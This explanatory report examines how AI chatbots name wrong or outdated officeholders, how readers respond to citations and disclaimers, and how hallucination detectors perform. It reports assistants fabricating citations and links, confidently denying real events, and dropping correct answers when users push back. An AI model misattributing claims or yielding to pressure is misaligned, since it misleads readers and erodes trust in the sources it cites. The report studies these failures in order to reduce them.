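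The share of readers who would notice that a text names the wrong minister is therefore unknown. It probably varies widely with the office. Americans would have been far more likely to notice Meta AI naming Joe Biden as president in January 2025 than Belgians would have been to notice Gemini naming the previous justice minister.

### Tone, citations and trusted names

Several broadcasters in the EBU study thought the assistants' manner made errors harder to notice. The Georgian broadcaster GPB wrote that the assistants "mimic journalistic authority – without journalistic rigor". A BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when a good journalist would have said that nobody knew. The assistants also almost never declined to answer a question.

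A confident wrong answer can even make readers doubt something they have right. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that none had been and suggested the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. A reader who vaguely but correctly remembers Varga's appointment could likewise come to doubt it.

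Citations can suggest thorough research without supporting the claims, which makes them less useful for checking an answer. Yle's reviewers described many of them as "ceremonial citations". Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the "Gulf of America" but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Swiss broadcaster SRF could not find many of ChatGPT's figures on Chinese exports in either cited source. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also produced plausible links to pages that did not exist.

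In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), 90 people in three groups saw statements about data, some of them deliberately wrong. They tended to rate statements with citations as more accurate. The citations linked to steps in a data analysis, so links to news articles might have a different effect.

The name of a news organization may also affect whether readers believe an answer. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. More than 90% of people who completely trusted the cited source trusted the AI answer, compared with about 25% of those who neither trusted nor distrusted the source and about 10% of those who completely distrusted it. The survey was for AOP, a publishers' body with an interest in showing that AI companies depend on its members. The results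 show only that trust in the source and trust in the answer are correlated, not that adding a trusted name to an answer would make people believe it.

If the name has that effect, a false attribution is especially misleading, because someone who trusts Yle may believe a claim that Yle never made. In the EBU study, 54% of Gemini's answers contained incorrect or unverifiable claims about their sources, though the wording of the test prompts may have raised that figure.

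In a separate BBC survey, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. Readers must notice the error to react this way, so a broadcaster may lose less trust when a summary names the wrong deputy minister than when it names the wrong pope.

### Checking and disclaimers

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy percent said generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking its output, 75% said they checked at least some of the time. People may overstate habits they consider responsible, so the true figure could be lower.

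About 13% said they always checked, while 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd or contradicted what they knew. The second habit catches obvious blunders, but most readers would miss the Hale error because the name gives them no reason to be suspicious. Kelley and colleagues warn of this problem with errors that are hard to detect.

Others said that checking took too long or defeated the purpose of using AI. Their objection is reasonable when little is at stake. If 2% of the names in a chatbot's answers are wrong and each check takes a minute, a reader spends an average of 50 minutes checking for every error found. That is too long for a quiz but may be worthwhile for a journalist about to publish a name.

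Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is a quick but poor check. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* cites research in which models abandoned correct answers after users challenged them, so if the chatbot then names a different officeholder, that doesn't prove the first name was wrong.

Many products also display a general notice that AI can make mistakes, often below the answer. Kelley and colleagues showed people hypothetical notices and asked them to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful. Respondents disliked general statements about mistakes and preferred instructions such as "Verify the results", though some wanted to know how to do that. The researchers advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which would benefit from displaying fewer warnings, but their criticism is reasonable because most respondents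 already knew that AI can make mistakes.

The survey measured which words people liked, not whether a notice helped them find errors or whether its position mattered. A notice below a long answer applies equally to every sentence, so it would give someone reading about the hospital bill no more reason to check the minister's name than the date of the vote. Some readers will also stop before they reach it.

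A warning about a particular answer seems more promising. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were less confident in explanations that began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, not a test of a finished product. A warning based on confidence also wouldn't help when the model was highly confident in an outdated answer. For officeholders, a note that the name may have changed since the training cutoff, like the one Anthropic requests from Claude in its prompts, would at least show the reader what to check.

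### Why chatbot users can still become better informed

The best evidence so far suggests that people who ask chatbots about politics do not end up misinformed, even if readers miss many errors. It comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study of British voters for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

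In a survey of 2,499 people just after the July 2024 general election, about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their vote, and 87% of those users considered the chatbots accurate. That rating is weak evidence of accuracy, because errors that users miss don't lower it.

The researchers then ran a randomized trial with 1,147 people. Participants rated their agreement with 16 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Half the statements were true and half were false, and they covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each participant researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and then rated all the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

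Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by nearly the same amount for chatbot users as for search users. In the statistical model, the effect of research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as practically zero. The interval extends beyond that range on both sides, so the trial can't rule out a small advantage for either method, but it found no sign of a large one. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20.

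In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support users' existing beliefs. Neither instruction made a clear difference to what people believed afterward.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report similar results from two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those who had no help and about as much as those who used Google.

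Participants could have missed errors despite these results, because the trials measured belief in statements chosen beforehand, not errors in the answers they received. A participant who researched health policy and learned the wrong name for the health minister would not have scored lower. Someone who learned five true things and one false one would also have become better informed on balance.

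Averages can hide rare errors even when a test covers them. Suppose a chatbot misleads one participant in 50 about one of the statements and moves that person's rating three points in the wrong direction. The group's average for that statement changes by only 3/50, or 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. A trial designed to detect broad changes in knowledge could easily miss such a small change, though the error might matter a great deal to someone given the wrong polling date.

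Web pages also contain errors, so it matters how AI answers compare with search results. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), teachers rated AI answers and individual search results for 100 questions from teachers in Sierra Leone, without knowing which was which. They judged 10% of the AI answers to contain inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the search results. The researchers confirmed hallucinations in at least three of the AI answers. But the ratings reflect only the errors that the teachers noticed, so well-written AI answers may have looked more accurate than they were. The teachers also saw only one search result at a time, while people who search can compare several.

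*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the British study, concludes that widespread concerns "may be somewhat exaggerated". It also notes that the study covered one country, one election and a handful of models in short sessions. The chatbots are now old, and Luettgau and colleagues note that newer ones usually search the web. The findings are good evidence that chatbots don't leave voters generally misinformed, but they don't show how many voters come away with a wrong name.

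## How software tries to detect a wrong name

A shortened version of the false sentence about Ines Varga's country reads, "The health minister, Tomas Hale, presented the hospital bill." Software can look for the error by asking the model the same question repeatedly to check whether the name changes, by reading the model's internal activity as it writes the name, or by comparing the sentence with an outside source.

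Most detectors produce a risk score for each answer. Researchers usually judge these scores by AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Steyvers and colleagues used the same measure for readers' confidence.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the best-known version of this approach. The method needs only a question and a model, and it works in three steps.

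1. The software asks the model the question several times, usually ten, with settings that allow the answers to vary.
2. A second language model compares the answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Ines Varga" and "The minister is Ines Varga" form one group.
3. The software calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

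SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of group c. If the developer can't see the model's token probabilities, P(c) is simply the share of answers in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this counting version worked about as well.

Suppose a chatbot answers "Who is the fisheries minister?" ten times. It names Jonas Reit four times, Petra Lunde three times and another politician three times. The semantic entropy is

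−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different names would give the maximum of about 2.30. With a cutoff of 0.5 nats, the software flags the answer.

Suppose the chatbot answers "Who is the health minister?" ten times and wrongly names Hale every time. All ten answers fall into one group with probability 1, so the entropy is 0 and the software doesn't flag the error. The same would happen if all ten answers named a former chancellor.

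The score also can't show which name is right. A nine-to-one split between Varga and Hale gives 0.33 nats, whichever name gets the nine answers.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated every difference in wording as a difference in meaning. But grouping answers by meaning can cause false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. The same could happen if only some answers about Varga gave the date she took office.

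To check longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times.

### Why a stable wrong name passes

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for errors that change at random from one attempt to the next. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

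Outdated answers are often consistent, because a model can be very confident in a name that was right before its cutoff. Ten attempts may not reveal even a less confident model's uncertainty. If the model gives Hale a probability of 95%, all ten answers will name him about 60% of the time. Web search may not help either, because ten answers based on the same old page will probably all repeat the name on it.

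Rewording the question may expose some errors but not others. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that persist across wordings from those that don't, and finds the persistent ones harder to correct and harder to detect from a model's expressed uncertainty. It calls the persistent errors confabulations, which is almost the opposite of how Farquhar uses the term.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY measured how often repeated answers agree on an error, using seven sets of questions and documents (*From Tokens to Semantics*, 2026). Depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell into one group in 39% to 99% of the cases the models got wrong, so the entropy was zero. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62.

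The 99% came from the set most like the problem of wrong ministers, a collection of invented financial texts with similar names and figures. The grouping method may explain part of this failure. Pawar and colleagues converted answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and grouped answers with similar lists, without checking whether the answers implied each other. Two paragraphs that differ only in a surname could therefore end up in the same group.

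A variant that measures how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups scored 0.75 on these texts for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for the standard method. This suggests that the answers differed in ways the grouping hid. But the variant scored only 0.47 for GPT-4.1-mini, so it isn't dependable.

Other successors to semantic entropy also use the probabilities of individual tokens. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score combines the model's uncertainty about each token with the variation in its confidence between answers. On finance and law questions, TopK scored 0.72 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.51 for standard semantic entropy. One wrong answer to these questions changed only the year in "December 15, 2022". TopK still fails when the model repeats a wrong name with high confidence. Among wrong answers that all fell into one group, 21% to 56% had a lower TopK score than the typical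 correct answer, depending on the set.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to recognize false names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes them (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025).

The researchers first needed labeled examples, so they asked several open models thousands of questions that called for specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail in the answers and marked it as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted both unsupported details and those impossible to settle as false, and gave every token in a detail the same label.

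These labels contain many mistakes. To test them, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as false.

For each token i, the basic probe calculates

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b),

where h_i is the list of numbers that represents the token in a late layer of the model. Training adjusts w and b, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model itself, called LoRA adapters. These can change what the model writes, so the researchers also tested a training method that penalizes such changes.

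The table gives results for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Detector | AUROC | False details caught when it flags 10% of true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long text | 0.71 | 39% |
| Basic probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The probe with adapters reached 0.98 on short trivia questions. However, Obeso and colleagues had removed every question that the model answered correctly in some of its five attempts and wrongly in others, which made the test easier.

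Probes also worked on text from other models, with an AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's answers. A newsroom could therefore run text from a closed commercial model through an open one and use a probe on the open model's activity, though this takes extra computing. The drop was larger when probes trained only on short answers were used on long text, where they scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text.

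*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, giving all of them the same model answers. In question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, the best classifier of the model's internal activity scored 0.82, while semantic entropy, using five samples, scored 0.63. A much simpler measure, how improbable the model's answer was, scored 0.76. No type of detector did best on every task.

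The comparison may favor trained classifiers, because they were trained on one part of each dataset and tested on another. Farquhar and colleagues found that a trained detector did worse on questions from a different source. A detector for political text would have to handle new names after every election.

### Whether a probe can recognize an outdated fact

Because Obeso and colleagues took their labels from the web, a probe can learn from examples in which the model is confidently wrong. But the probe's only input is the model's activity. If the training data for the model included thousands of accurate articles about Hale and none about Varga, the model's activity when it writes "Hale" probably looks much the same as when it names a minister still in office. The probe could learn to flag all statements about current ministers, but it would then flag correct names too.

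A model whose weights contain both names might show some sign of the conflict, but the classifier that Hossain and colleagues trained to recognize such conflicts did little or no better than chance. Obeso and colleagues' probes detected wrong answers to mathematics problems despite not being trained on such problems, so the probes may pick up a broader signal of correctness. A model can have the information needed to recognize a mistake in algebra, but it can't have news of a reshuffle after its cutoff.

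Passing the text through a newer model is more promising. If that model's training text included Varga's appointment, Hale's name might produce a different pattern of activity. The transfer results make this plausible, but the experiments didn't compare models by training cutoff.

Probes for false details also have a problem with substitutions in general. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors assert a wrong relationship between real things, leaving no single invented detail to find. These probes are well suited to detecting an invented politician like Daniel Orsk, but Hale is a real person and health minister is a real office, so the error is only in the pairing. Claude sometimes labeled a longer phrase when it couldn't trace the error to one detail, so the probes may catch some of these cases.

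### Checking the claim against a source

An outside source can supply the information that the model lacks. For the sentence about Hale, a checker has to:

1. extract the claim that Tomas Hale was the health minister when the speech took place;
2. work out which Tomas Hale, which country's ministry and which date the claim refers to;
3. find evidence about that office on that date;
4. decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

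*Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares claims with a reference text and marks the words that lack support. It builds up each claim step by step, adding detail each time. Given "Enoki is a mushroom cultivated in northern China", it first checks whether the mushroom is cultivated in China, then whether it is cultivated in northern China. If only the second check fails, the system marks the added detail.

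This approach could mark the wrong words when an answer is out of date. "Tomas Hale was the health minister" might pass because it is true of an earlier period. "Tomas Hale was the health minister on 4 March 2026" would fail, but the system might mark the date when the writer needs to change the name.

Long reference texts cause another difficulty because Enoki divides them into sections, compares the claim with each one and keeps only the highest level of support. An article about the health ministry might describe Hale's policies in one section and his departure in another, and the first could be enough to support the claim that Hale is the minister.

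### Records with start and end dates

A table of officeholders avoids both problems because it records when each person held the post.

| Person | Office | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas Hale | Health minister | 9 May 2022 | 17 November 2025 |
| Ines Varga | Health minister | 17 November 2025 | None |

The checker finds the office, selects the row that covers 4 March 2026 and compares the names. It can flag Hale and suggest Varga after a single lookup. Wikidata, which Hossain and colleagues used for their handovers, contains many such records.

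The method depends on complete records. If a deputy runs the ministry for three weeks while Varga is ill, the table may not list an acting minister. If a reshuffle merges health with social affairs, the old post may end and a new one begin, so the checker may find no health minister even though Varga still does the job. Many local posts have no entry.

An out-of-date table is worse than a missing one. If nobody has entered Varga's appointment, Hale's row has no end date, so the checker will wrongly approve Hale and flag Varga. A safer rule is to treat such a row as evidence only up to the date when someone last confirmed it.

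Even a perfect table shows only who held the office, not who gave the speech. Hale might still be a member of parliament and have spoken about the bill. In that case his title is wrong, and replacing his name with Varga's would attribute the speech to the wrong person. The software should therefore flag the sentence for a person to check instead of correcting it automatically.

### Training and testing on false names

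Finding and labeling real errors takes a lot of work, so some developers plant errors in correct text. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o do this for their detector, HAD, which they trained on about 90,000 examples. The main version correctly judged whether text contained hallucinations in 89.1% of test examples. The researchers had checked the test examples by hand. Half contained errors, most of them also planted by GPT-4o.

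The detector correctly identified 74% of fabricated entities such as Orsk, but only 32% of factual recall errors and 17% of factual inference errors. The last two classes matter most here because they best fit a wrong date and a former minister. The detector often labeled these errors as correct text. The samples were small, with 66 recall errors and 54 inference errors.

Giving HAD related passages from Wikipedia raised its F1 score from 27 to 52 for inference errors but only from 36 to 38 for recall errors. The F1 score combines missed errors and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100. Looking up the facts may therefore help more with confusions between people or periods than with other mistakes.

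Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* that planted errors can be unrealistic. This could be a serious problem for detecting wrong officeholders. If a program replaces Varga with a random politician, a detector can learn to flag names that seem out of place, and it may then miss Hale, whose name fits the sentence.

Yeh and colleagues built a test set, HalluEntity, from errors that ChatGPT had made in 157 biographies. GPT-4o matched true and false claims to the words that expressed them, and the researchers corrected the results. The set contains 18,785 words and phrases, 15% of them false. The researchers then tested how well five scores based on token probabilities detected the false ones. The best had an AUROC of 0.78. At its best cutoff, it caught 66% of the false items, but only 38% of the items it flagged were false.

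That AUROC may overstate how well the detector works, because the set includes prepositions and other words that are rarely false. The errors also appear in a different position than in the example about Hale. In the set, 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six, but a minister's name often comes near the beginning.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

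Even a detector that catches most errors can be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose a news site checks 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. If the detector catches 90% of the false claims and flags 10% of the true ones, it will flag 18 false claims and 98 true ones.

It flags 18 false claims and 98 true ones, a total of 116. The share of flags that are real errors is

18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16%.

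The share is low because so many of the claims are true. If 20% of the claims were false, 69% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The next table applies the published detection rates to the same 1,000 claims, though the rates might differ in text with fewer errors. The false-alarm rate for HalluEntity is calculated from the published results.

| Detector | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Total flags | Flags that are real errors |
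|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 10% | 116 | 16% |
| Probe with adapters, Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 10% | 112 | 13% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, on planted errors | 81% | 16% | 171 | 9% |
| Best score on HalluEntity | 66% | 19% | 199 | 7% |
| Example with fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 28 | 65% |

Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% helps far more than catching the last few errors. Even if the detector in the first row caught every false claim, only 17% of its flags would be real errors.

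Whether 16% is good enough depends on who sees the flags. An editor who spent a minute on each of the 116 flags would find 18 errors, or one about every six and a half minutes, compared with one every 50 minutes when checking every claim. A reader who saw the same flags in a chatbot's answer would find that five out of six were wrong and might soon ignore them.

The claims that pass look much safer, since only two of the remaining 884 are false. But a detector based on repeated answers is likely to miss the wrong names that the model gives most consistently, such as that of a former minister.

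A system can also withhold flagged answers, but it then withholds some correct ones too. When Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B abstain on SimpleQA questions whenever a probe's score was too high, meaningfully reducing hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested removed a much smaller share of correct answers, though they tested it on stronger models.

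### The best results of 2026 and their cost

The leading 2026 results come from different tests, so small differences between the scores below mean little. None of the scores is specific to officeholders.

| Method and test | AUROC | What the method needs | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method on each of Pawar and colleagues' seven sets, GPT-5.4 | 0.67 to 0.81 | Repeated answers and usually token probabilities | Ten or 20 more answers |
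| Best classifier of internal activity in question answering, four small open models | 0.78 to 0.82 | The model's weights and a training set | Little, once trained |
| Enoki on HalluEntity | 0.80 | A reliable reference text | Extracting and checking each fact |

Repeated sampling is the easiest method to add to a commercial chatbot, but it is expensive. If each answer costs one cent, generating ten more for each of a million questions costs $100,000. The software also has to compare the answers. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure needs 18 short checks for ten identical answers and up to 90 for ten different ones. Li, Fang and colleagues found that methods that generated repeated answers consistently took longer than those that used a single answer.

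A basic probe adds almost no delay because it reads activity that the model produces anyway. Most of the cost comes earlier, when Claude or a similar system searches the web to label thousands of answers. Other developers can avoid some of this cost because Obeso and colleagues released their labeled data, and a probe trained on one model's answers can work well on another's.

Systems that check claims against sources differ most in how much time and computation they need. According to Obeso and colleagues, older systems could split one sentence into tens of claims, each needing several searches and language-model calls. Enoki's faster versions extract facts with fixed grammatical rules or a small trained model, and keep most of Enoki's improvement over earlier detectors with roughly a hundredth of the delay.

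Enoki scored an AUROC of 0.80 on HalluEntity, only slightly higher than the 0.78 that GPT-5.2 achieved with a prompt. Some disagreement is unavoidable in tests like these: two people who marked unsupported words in 100 answers from Rykov and colleagues' own dataset agreed on only about 80% of the characters.

A dated record of officeholders is probably the best place to start, because each name needs only one lookup and the check doesn't depend on what the model learned. The main difficulty is keeping the record up to date, which is also a problem for lists of officeholders in system prompts. This is easier for a publisher that covers one parliament, where an editor could update a few hundred posts after each reshuffle.
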